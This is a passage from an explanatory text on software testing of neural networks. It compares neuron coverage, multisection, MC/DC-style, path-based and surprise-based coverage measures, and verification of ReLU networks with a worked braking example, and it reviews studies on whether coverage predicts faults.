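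The coverage term may also have had little influence on the thousands of failures in the main experiment. DeepXplore needed only nine starting images to cover all the neurons it was counting in the digit networks. With 2,000 starting images and a threshold of 0, it would soon have had few inactive neurons left to activate.

### Nearly full coverage from 25 images

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), judged neuron coverage too weak a criterion because a handful of inputs can reach 100%. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review of the field, reports from their work that 25 random MNIST images brought a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage while missing many of its errors. High coverage seems hard to reach at a threshold of 0.75, where all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the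 three digit networks.

The threshold accounts for much of the difference. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as covered as soon as it is on, however small its output. Suppose each neuron is on for a share p of all images, independently of the other images in the suite. The expected coverage from k random images is then:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each neuron activates on 30% of images, expected coverage is 97% with ten images and 99.99% with 25. If a higher threshold lowers that rate to 1%, expected coverage is 10% with ten images and 22% with 25. Real neurons activate at different rates, and a few that rarely activate can keep coverage just below 100%.

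Coverage also depends on the network. The digit networks of Sun and colleagues had between 152 and 378 hidden neurons, all in fully connected layers. The photograph networks in DeepXplore had up to 94,059 neurons, and ten random inputs covered at most 1.5% of them. Rescaling probably contributes to this low figure, because one very high output in a large layer lowers the rescaled values of all the others.

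Sekhon and Fleming found an even more extreme case in LeNet-1, a digit network with 52 neurons. At a threshold of 0, two images covered every neuron, because most images activate nearly all of them. The search continued to find many failures after that. They also report that, at the same threshold, ten random images covered only 30.5% of neurons on average across three digit networks, which is hard to reconcile with the LeNet-1 result. The stated threshold may be an error, because 30.5% is exactly the average of the three figures Pei and colleagues published for a threshold of 0.75.

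Neuron coverage is easy to complete partly because each neuron must be on once but never off, whereas branch coverage requires both outcomes of every decision. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* therefore treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. Sun and colleagues responded with stricter criteria based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

### Adding coverage to existing attacks

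None of this shows whether suites with higher neuron coverage find more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites to find out. They began with two adversarial attacks, which are algorithms for finding adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) limits how much each pixel may change and looks within that limit for the change that most increases the network's error.

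To raise neuron coverage, they added a regularizer to both attacks, meaning an extra term in the quantity that the algorithm optimises. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the algorithm then minimises:

(how well the network still does) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the outputs in the chosen layers)

The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a layer's outputs are from an even distribution. If one of four neurons produces 70% of the layer's total output and the others produce 10% each, the divergence is about 0.45. If all four produce the same output, it is 0. Evening out the layer tends to raise the lower outputs, and some of them cross the threshold. The researchers set λ to 0 and to six values between 1 and 100,000, and applied the regularizer to one layer at a time.

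The 2020 experiment used eight networks. Four read MNIST digits, two classified small photographs from the CIFAR10 collection, and two were versions of DAVE-2, Nvidia's network for steering a car. For each test suite, the researchers took 100 random images, the same number from every class, and altered them with an attack. They then measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

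Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Averaged over the eight networks, the original images covered 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 22.8%, 4.8% and 1.2% at the three higher thresholds.

The figures are not directly comparable with those for DeepXplore. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 neurons in DAVE-2, where Pei and colleagues counted 1,560. The counts probably differ because a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in an image, and a researcher can count the filter either once or once for each position.

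The regularizer raised coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by 17% on average. In the smallest digit network, coverage rose from 61% of neurons to about 75%. In the large photograph networks, the average increases were only 4% and 7%. For one version of DAVE-2, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on average. The experiment therefore tests large increases in coverage on some networks and very small ones on others.

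### The three outcomes

Harel-Canada and colleagues judged every suite in three ways.

The 2020 experiment measured failures by the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. A steering network outputs an angle, so the experiment divided the range of angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and treated each as a class.

To measure how natural the altered pictures looked, the researchers used two existing scores for computer-generated images. The Inception Score is high when a separate network recognises each picture clearly and the pictures show many kinds of things. The Fréchet Inception Distance is low when the altered pictures statistically resemble the originals. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so the researchers applied both only to the photograph and steering networks.

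They called the third outcome output impartiality. It shows how evenly the network's answers are spread over the possible classes. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in class k and there are C classes, the score is:

−Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub> / log C

With ten classes, the score is 1 if every class gets a tenth of the answers, 0.30 if two classes get half each, and 0 if one class gets them all. A low score means the suite leaves many of the network's possible answers untried.

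Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations for failures and 64 for impartiality. Naturalness also had 64, from two scores on four networks. The researchers counted the correlations that were positive and strong, which they defined as 0.7 or more.

| Outcome | Strong positive | Weaker positive | Negative | No correlation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 | 21 | 33 | 8 |
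| Naturalness | 1 | 19 | 44 | 0 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 36 | 21 | 4 |

"Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?" (2020) concluded that higher neuron coverage leads to tests that find fewer failures, use less natural images and produce more biased predictions. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Failures

Both strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and failures, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack. ResNet56, a photograph network, had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of its eight cases. Other networks had negative correlations, as low as −0.83. The average across networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, and −0.38 for the Carlini-Wagner attack at a threshold of 0.

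The most negative value is weak evidence. It came from DenseNet121, the other photograph network, at a threshold of 0, where the original images already covered 96.5% of the neurons and the regularizer never raised that figure by more than 0.06%. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider a threshold of 0 unsuitable for comparisons.

These figures show that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to the number of failures, but not that high coverage generally goes with fewer failures. The attack success rates are stronger evidence of harm. Without the regularizer, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average. The rate was 53% at λ = 1 and fell at every further step, reaching 35% at λ = 100,000.

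This drop resembles the one in DeepXplore, which found fewer failures when Pei and colleagues switched on its coverage term. In both cases, an algorithm that had been free to concentrate on failures was given a second objective. Almost any second objective could have had a similar effect, so the drop does not prove that the newly activated neurons were the reason. The trade-off also did not always occur, since the attack succeeded on every image in about 23% of the suites.

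### Naturalness

The evidence against neuron coverage is clearest for naturalness. Coverage correlated positively, on average, with the Fréchet distance for both attacks at all four thresholds, so suites with higher coverage tended to look less like the original images. The correlation was highest, at 0.97, for one version of DAVE-2 under PGD.

Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate the effect with two test suites. The first had 29% coverage and a Fréchet distance of 0.10, and the second had 33% coverage and a distance of 2.96. Both contained visibly distorted images, but the distortion was much worse in the second.

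Their statement that higher coverage "invariably" increases the distance is too strong. The correlation was negative in 8 of 32 cases, though never stronger than −0.31. More than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to PGD's fixed limit on changes, which leaves little room for naturalness to vary.

A failure on an unnatural image, one that no camera would produce, is little evidence of how the network will behave in use. The researchers examined tests from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a related tool for driving. They found many road scenes that kept their original steering angles even though the images had turned completely white and neither a person nor a program could steer from them.

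### Spread of answers

Suites with higher neuron coverage tended to have a slightly more even spread of answers, contrary to the conclusion. Of the 64 correlations, 39 were positive, and the average was positive for both attacks at every threshold, although usually weak.

A separate experiment on one network that classifies digits better supports the claim of bias. Harel-Canada and colleagues first measured how many neurons ordinary images of each digit activate. Images of 8 tended to activate the most and images of 6 the fewest. They then took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8.

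An algorithm can evidently activate more neurons by making every input look more like an 8. This is a weakness of coverage as a target, but the correlations suggest that it does not appear in every network or under every setting.

### A poor target or a useless measure?

Harel-Canada and colleagues write, "We do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless," but they warn researchers against making it the goal of test generation. They recommend aiming for failures, natural images and varied answers together. They also compare their result with earlier doubts about code coverage.

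The 2020 paper argues that maximising neuron coverage would mislead even if every neuron detected one clear feature. Suppose a driving network has one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, so the suite could reach full coverage without a picture of only a vehicle, only a stop sign, or neither. LeNet-1's 52 neurons have 2<sup>52</sup>, or about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, conceivable combinations of on and off, and an algorithm that maximises neuron coverage can favour the single combination in which every neuron is on.

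Pei and colleagues justified neuron coverage partly by citing research suggesting that each neuron tends to extract its own feature, though they noted that people cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. But Harel-Canada and colleagues point to later work in which a single neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. If a picture of a cat activates that neuron, the neuron counts as covered even though its response to cars is untested.

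The experiment is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether an existing set of real photographs is varied enough. Every suite consisted of 100 images that an attack had altered, so the researchers never compared ordinary test sets with different levels of coverage. The attack's settings may also have affected both coverage and failures. For example, a higher limit on pixel changes makes an attack more likely to succeed and can activate different neurons. The correlations combine suites with different limits, target layers and values of λ, so they cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

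For that tester, the result with 25 images is the more serious problem. At a threshold of 0, a small test set can reach nearly full coverage, so thousands more images would barely raise it. At a higher threshold, coverage has room to rise, but nobody knows how many of the uncovered neurons realistic images could activate. Low coverage can still be informative if one test set covers far fewer neurons than another on the same network at the same threshold. Full coverage shows only that each neuron exceeded the chosen threshold at least once.

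*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial defence of coverage-driven testing. It replicates a different critique, by Yan and others, which found that coverage-driven methods expose fewer defects than gradient-based attacks and do less to make networks robust. The replication also found the coverage-driven methods less effective, but retraining networks on examples from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had uncovered.

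This supports Pei and colleagues' 2017 argument that finding fewer failures can be worthwhile if they are of a different kind. Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment cannot rule this out, because they counted failing images without examining whether the failures had different causes. It is still uncertain whether coverage explains this result, because coverage-driven methods may also alter images in ways that gradient-based attacks do not. Yang and colleagues checked one such explanation by restricting the coverage-driven methods to changes that a gradient can follow, and the retraining still failed to repair the defects.

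## Network measures modelled on branches and paths

Neuron coverage does not record how strongly a neuron activates or which other neurons are active at the same time. Starting in 2018, researchers proposed finer measures, several modelled on branch and path coverage. A network small enough to work through by hand shows what these measures can and cannot detect.

### A braking network with three neurons

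Take the vehicle from the braking plan, with an obstacle x metres ahead, where x runs from 0 to 10. The correct rule is to brake below 3 metres. This time a network makes the decision, using three ReLU neurons:

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(3 − x)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x − 3)

h<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(x − 8)

The network combines their outputs into a score and brakes if the score is positive:

score = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> + 4h<sub>3</sub>

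Tests at 1 and 9 metres both pass. At 1 metre only h<sub>1</sub> is on, the score is 2 and the vehicle brakes. At 9 metres h<sub>2</sub> outputs 6 and h<sub>3</sub> outputs 1, so the score is −6 + 4 = −2 and the vehicle drives. Together the two tests switch on every neuron, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is 100%.

An activation pattern records which neurons are on for one input. Three neurons could have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 patterns, but h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are never on together, and h<sub>3</sub> is on only when h<sub>2</sub> is on. That leaves three patterns, apart from the single point x = 3, where all the neurons are off.

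| Distance in metres | Neurons on | Score | Network's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | h<sub>1</sub> | 3 − x | Brake | Brake |
| 3 to 8 | h<sub>2</sub> | 3 − x | Drive | Drive |
| 8 to 10 | h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> | 3x − 29 | Drive, but brake above 9.67 | Drive |

A third test at 5 metres also passes, and the three tests cover all three patterns. But the network brakes unnecessarily when the obstacle is more than about 9.67 metres away, because 3x − 29 is positive there.

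One test per leaf was enough to show what the braking plan does, because each leaf holds a single action. Within an activation pattern, by contrast, the same neurons stay on and the score is a linear function of the input. That function can change sign, so the decision can change without any neuron switching on or off.

Sun and colleagues compare covering every activation pattern to path coverage. They call the measure safety coverage, a name that promises more than the braking network delivers:

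safety coverage = patterns that the tests produced / patterns that can occur

### Dividing each neuron's output into sections

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five measures that look at how strongly neurons respond. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron. *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

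KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

If the training data for the braking network covered 0 to 10 metres, h<sub>3</sub> ranged from 0 to 2. With k = 2, the upper section runs from 1 to 2, and a test at 9.2 metres covers it and passes. With k = 6, the top section starts at 1.67, which h<sub>3</sub> reaches at 9.67 metres, where the failures begin. Full coverage would then require a test that exposes the fault. But a tester who doesn't know where the fault is can't tell that k must be at least 6.

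Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 and 10,000. For LeNet-1, a digit network with 52 neurons, this gives 52,000 and 520,000 sections. The 10,000 MNIST test images reached 64.5% of the sections at k = 1,000 and 37.3% at k = 10,000. Each image reaches at most one section per neuron, so the number of images limits the share of sections that can be reached. The two photograph networks were tested with 5,000 images, which could reach at most 50% of the sections at k = 10,000. The images reached 13.5% in one network and 22.8% in the other.

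Two further measures look outside the range seen in training. *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two regions to reach, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest:

NBC = (neurons pushed above + neurons pushed below) / (2 × number of neurons)

*Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper regions. Some lower regions are infeasible because a ReLU that output 0 for any training input cannot go lower. The tester can also widen the recorded range so that only more extreme outputs count. On LeNet-1, boundary coverage from the MNIST test images was 43.3% with the recorded range and 8.7% after the researchers widened it by one standard deviation at each end.

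If the braking network's training data had stopped at 9 metres, boundary coverage would require a test with h<sub>3</sub> above 1. The tester would rightly try distances beyond 9 metres, but a test at 9.1 metres would meet the requirement and pass.

The last two measures rank the neurons within each layer by activity. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. On LeNet-1 it was 61.5% for k = 1 and 92.3% for k = 3. *Top-k neuron patterns* is the number of different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers, that the tests produce. This number has no maximum to compare it with. On the photograph networks, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different patterns even at k = 1, so the measure gave little information beyond the number of images.

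Ma and colleagues then added adversarial examples to the test images, and coverage generally rose. On LeNet-4, one attack raised coverage of the 10,000 sections per neuron from 39.7% to 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of finding defects. However, the enlarged suites had twice as many images, and adding tests can never lower these measures. They did not compare these suites with ones enlarged by the same number of ordinary images.

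### MC/DC in aircraft software

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a strict criterion related to branch coverage. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression in a program, and its conditions are the parts that make it up. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Sun and colleagues note that aviation guidance uses MC/DC for the most critical software.

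Suppose an aircraft may use reverse thrust only if its left or right wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever:

allow = (left or right) and lever

Four tests, arranged as in an example by Sun and colleagues, give full MC/DC:

| Test | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
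| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 already take both branches and give every condition both values. But all three conditions differ between them, so they don't show which one changed the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the left wheels, tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. If a programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "left and lever", the program would pass the first three tests and fail the fourth.

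A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2<sup>n</sup> to cover every combination. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

### Aviation guidance and learned models

Like other kinds of code coverage, MC/DC requires very little testing when engineers apply it to the code that runs a neural network. The same line can evaluate every ReLU, so a single image that activates one neuron but not another satisfies MC/DC for that line.

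The aviation standards developers SAE International and EUROCAE jointly issued a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). They found existing aeronautical standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and called for new means of compliance, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. They also outlined what a new standard would require.

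SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing that standard in a joint committee. A presentation on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, so in August 2025 the industry still had no finished joint standard for learned models that could settle what should replace MC/DC.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning based on learning assurance, explainability and ethics-based assessment. Learning assurance means evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the process that trained the model. It covers the data and the training, which ordinary structural coverage of the finished code does not examine.

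### MC/DC between neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Each requirement is a pair of neurons from neighbouring layers. Two tests cover the pair if both neurons change from one test to the other while the rest of the earlier layer stays sufficiently similar.

A true-or-false condition can change in only one way, but a neuron can either switch on or off (a sign change) or change its value substantially without switching (a value change). This gives four variants:

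| Variant | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | None switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | None switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | None switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | None switches | Changes value without switching |

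For each variant, coverage is:

neuron pairs covered by some two tests in the suite / all neuron pairs

In the variants that involve values, the tester must decide how large a change must be to count. Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices are experimental. They set no minimum change for the condition neuron. The tester can also replace single neurons with groups that represent a feature, and must then choose the groups.

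Sign-sign coverage can expose the fault in the braking network if the sign of the score counts as the decision. Neuron h<sub>3</sub> is off at 5 metres and on at 9, and the other two neurons do not switch. But the score is negative at both distances, so these tests do not cover the pair. With h<sub>3</sub> on, the score becomes positive only above 9.67 metres, which means any test that completes the pair also reveals the failure. Safety coverage misses the fault because the score has no ReLU, so its sign is not part of the activation pattern.

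Some requirements are infeasible, as in ordinary programs. In a correct version of the network, h<sub>3</sub> would never turn the score positive, so no tests could cover the pair. Except at x = 3, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> always switch together, so no test can meet a requirement that either one switch alone.

Sun and colleagues tested ten small digit-recognition networks by searching for suitable pairs of inputs. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. They also proved that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, since a decision neuron that switches must be on in one of the two tests.

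Coverage rises slowly when a measure has many requirements. In a session printed in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), sign-sign coverage was 0.0034% after ten generated tests, which corresponds to 4 of 116,000 requirements. A relaxed version, which lets several condition neurons change at once, reached 1.37% after ten tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left these measures out of its main experiments because of the computation they require, but in a small trial, sign-sign coverage correlated negatively with the share of adversarial inputs.

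*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that computes all four variants for a given test set and uses the training data to estimate the thresholds that some measures need. The figures are hard to compare between networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) found that sign-value and value-value coverage fell as networks became deeper.

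Sekhon and Fleming object that the four variants leave out how neurons in the same layer act together. They also say the method assumes fully connected layers, although Sun and colleagues report applying it to convolutional networks. Sekhon and Fleming's alternative takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requires each pair among the three to show all four combinations of on and off. LeNet-5, with 268 neurons, has 651,720 such triplets. Ten random images covered 8.9% of the requirements on average across three digit-recognition networks, and 550 generated tests covered 31%.

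### Paths through the layers

DeepPath, a set of coverage measures by Wang and colleagues, is based on paths of neurons that span more than two layers. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), DeepPath treats a network as a weighted graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A path consists of one neuron from each of several successive layers. Testers can aim to cover paths whose neurons are all on, or every on-and-off sequence along a path. They have to choose the path length and when a neuron counts as on.

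One of Sun and colleagues' digit networks has four hidden layers with 59, 94, 56 and 45 neurons. Multiplying these gives 13,975,920 paths through all four layers. Each path has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 conceivable on-and-off sequences. The total is about 224 million sequences, far fewer than the 2<sup>254</sup> conceivable activation patterns of the whole network. One input can cover many paths at once. If half the neurons in each layer are on, a sixteenth of the paths are fully on.

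An on-and-off sequence does not show whether the neurons on the path mattered to the answer, so Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, tried to select the ones that did. Their neuron path coverage uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's score for the class it chose and distributes that score backwards through the layers. Each neuron receives a share, positive if it supported the answer and negative if it counted against it, and the shares in each layer add up to the score.

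The critical decision path consists of the neurons with the largest positive shares in each layer, taken in order until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. Suppose the score is 10 and five neurons in a layer have shares of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. With α = 0.7 the path includes the first two, whose shares add up to 8. With α = 0.9 it includes the first three.

Xie and colleagues checked these paths by setting neurons to zero. In a digit-recognition network at α = 0.8, the paths contained 12.8% of the neurons in each layer on average. Zeroing these neurons changed the network's answer on 95.8% of the training images, while zeroing all the others changed it on only 1.9%. The selection worked less well for a network trained on ten ImageNet classes. Its paths contained 41% of the neurons at α = 0.7 and almost 99% at α = 1, where nearly every image had the same path as a result.

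The next step condenses the paths of the training data. For each class, the method sorts the paths into k clusters of similar ones and keeps the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of the paths in a cluster. It then compares the path of each test with these typical paths, one layer at a time:

similarity = neurons in both paths / neurons in either path

The similarity lies between 0 and 1, and the tester divides this range into m equal buckets. The structure-based version of the measure is:

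SNPC = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × m)

Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets, which gives 40,000 requirements for ten classes, four clusters per class and five layers. Many of these requirements may be infeasible. In a layer of ten neurons, for example, the similarity is a fraction with a denominator of at most ten, and only 32 such fractions are greater than 0 and no greater than 1. No test could therefore fill at least 168 of the 200 buckets for that layer.

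The measure groups tests into buckets by how similar their paths are to the typical one, although its name suggests that it counts paths. Two tests can therefore follow entirely different paths and still fall in the same bucket. A second version, ANPC, compares how strongly the neurons respond instead of which neurons are on the path. It measures the distance to the most similar training example in the cluster, and the tester must also set an upper limit for that distance.

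### Distance from the training data

The idea of sorting tests into buckets came from surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They argue that a good test suite should range from inputs similar to the training data to very different ones. For each input, they record the chosen neurons' outputs as a list of numbers, called an activation trace, and measure how far this trace is from those of the training data.

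They offer two ways to measure surprise. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one, and takes the negative logarithm of that density:

LSA(x) = −log(density at the trace of x)

The distance-based version works only for classification. Let a be the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class that the network chose. Let b be the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. Then:

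DSA(x) = a / b

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper bound U into n buckets and gives the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo point out that, unlike branch coverage, the measure has no finite set of targets, because an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. They compare the upper bound to the limits that testers set on paths through loops. Without an upper bound, a tester could raise the coverage of an animal classifier by testing it on images of traffic signs.

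The bound can also exclude a real failure. Suppose the braking network was trained on the whole-number distances from 1 to 9 metres. At 9.8 metres it wrongly brakes, and the nearest training example with the same answer is 2 metres. Their traces are (0, 6.8, 1.8) and (1, 0, 0), so a is about 7.1. The nearest training example to 2 metres with the other answer is 3 metres, with the trace (0, 0, 0), so b is 1 and the surprise is 7.1. This is far higher than the surprise of a correctly handled test at 9.2 metres, which is only 0.05. But with U = 2, a bound that Xie and colleagues used for this measure, 7.1 falls outside every bucket, so the failure adds nothing to coverage.

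The settings also determine the minimum number of tests a suite must contain, assuming that every requirement is feasible and that the tester finds ideal inputs.

| Measure | Main settings | Fewest tests for full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | k | k |
| Neuron boundary | Widening of the training range | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | k | Neurons in the widest layer, divided by k |
| Sign-sign | Neurons or groups | One more than the neurons in the widest condition layer |
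| Fully active paths | Path length, threshold | 1 |
| Neuron path coverage | α, β, clusters, buckets; upper bound for ANPC | Classes × buckets |
| Surprise coverage | Layer, upper bound, buckets | Number of buckets |
| Activation patterns | When a neuron counts as on | Number of patterns that can occur |

The minimum number of tests a measure requires does not show how well it detects faults. Setting k to 10,000 sections per neuron requires at least 10,000 tests of the braking network, although six sections per neuron would have been enough.

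### Solving each pattern exactly

In the braking example, solving the linear function for each pattern shows whether and where it changes sign. With h<sub>2</sub> and h<sub>3</sub> on, the network brakes when 3x − 29 > 0, that is, when x > 29/3. In the other two patterns, the same kind of calculation confirms that the network follows the rule at every distance. Together, these three short calculations determine what the network does for all values of x.

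This is verification rather than testing. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that a verification method must provide a provable guarantee for its result. In the strongest case, it either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, such as x = 9.8. Testing takes less computation but doesn't provide that guarantee.

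With one input, two tests per pattern could also show whether the decision changes within that pattern. A linear function takes its highest and lowest values at the ends of an interval, so tests just above 8 metres and at 10 metres would be enough for the interval between them. With many inputs, the interval becomes a region with far too many corners to test. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a box with 784 dimensions has 2<sup>784</sup> corners.

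Linear programming is a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints without checking every corner of the region they define. Sun and colleagues used it to generate tests for their MC/DC variants. Their program starts from an existing input and fixes an activation pattern. If a neuron is on, its weighted sum must be zero or more, and its output equals that sum. If a neuron is off, its sum must be negative, and its output is zero. The solver then looks for the input closest to the original that meets the test requirement. Fixing the pattern removes all the on-or-off choices, so the solver can handle each such problem efficiently.

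Verification also needs a property to check. The braking rule is one, but nobody can write a formula that separates all pictures of cats from all other pictures. Researchers often check local robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one. A proof of local robustness covers all those nearby images, but not a cat photographed from a different angle.

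### Up to 2<sup>N</sup> patterns

Verifying a whole network this way would require solving every pattern that can occur. Each of N neurons can be on or off, so there may be as many as 2<sup>N</sup> patterns. All the neuron counts below except the first come from Ma and colleagues, and the last column assumes that every neuron can switch independently.

| Network | Neurons | Conceivable patterns |
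|---|---|---|
| Braking network | 3 | 8 |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 52 | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 268 | 4.7 × 10<sup>80</sup> |
| VGG-19 (photographs) | 16,168 | 1.1 × 10<sup>4,867</sup> |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 94,059 | 3.8 × 10<sup>28,314</sup> |

Even at a million patterns per second, LeNet-1 would take about 143 years. Adding a single neuron would double that.

Many patterns may be impossible. In the braking network, five of the eight cannot occur over any interval of distance. With one input and one layer, each neuron switches at most once as the input increases, so N neurons produce at most N + 1 patterns over intervals. With two inputs, each neuron's switching points form a line across the input plane. Ten neurons have 1,024 conceivable patterns, but ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, each with one pattern.

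This reduction depends on the network having few inputs. When a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the geometry allows up to 2<sup>N</sup> patterns. In an image network, limits on pixel brightness exclude some of these patterns, but no simple formula gives the number. A tester who has seen a million patterns therefore doesn't know what share of the total that is.

Some verification methods rule out whole groups of patterns at once, and others calculate approximate bounds on the output, so they need not list the patterns one at a time. But Huang and colleagues report that checking even simple constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. At the time of their survey, verification worked either on small networks or with approximations, and they presented testing as a less computationally demanding complement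 for larger networks.

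## Studies of whether coverage predicts faults

A tester who cannot verify a network needs to know whether test suites with higher coverage find more of its faults. Researchers have studied the same question for ordinary programs for decades. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reviewed twelve such studies and found little agreement. Eight found a link between coverage and fault detection that did not depend on suite size, but the link was not always strong, and in some studies it appeared only at very high coverage.

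A suite of 1,000 tests usually runs more of a program, and finds more faults, than a suite of three. In a sample that includes suites of such different sizes, coverage and faults found will therefore rise together, even if coverage doesn't help in choosing between two suites of the same size.

### Suites of equal size in ordinary programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests at random from the developers' own suites for five Java programs. They made 1,000 suites of each size, starting at 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 for the programs that had enough. This gave 31,000 suites in total. They used mutants as faults, between 9,552 and 50,302 per program. They left out any mutant that the developers' full suite missed, assuming that it behaved like the original program. This removed 35% of the mutants for one program.

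Each suite received two scores. The raw score is the share of all remaining mutants that the suite killed. The normalised score counts only mutants on lines that the suite ran, so it measures how well the suite checks the code it reaches. Suppose suite A runs 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), but A has the higher normalised score.

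To relate the scores to coverage they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of suites. If the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score in 90% of pairs and the lower score in 10%, τ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it wins only half the time, τ is 0. With suites of all sizes mixed together, branch coverage gave these values:

| Program | Lines of Java | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
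|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Closure Compiler | 724,089 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 0.80 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. The raw score still generally had a moderate correlation with coverage (0.4 to 0.7 on their scale), while the normalised score had a low one (below 0.4). The correlation dropped to essentially zero for Joda Time and remained strongest for Apache POI, where it ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for the raw score.

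Stricter coverage criteria were no better at predicting a suite's effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured statement coverage and modified condition coverage, which requires every combination of the conditions in a decision. The suites ranked almost identically on all three measures, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92. They concluded that low coverage can indicate under-tested code but that a coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite. They also suggested that the aviation requirement for full MC/DC may raise costs without raising quality. They had little data on that last point, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage and the aviation rule concerns suites that reach 100%.

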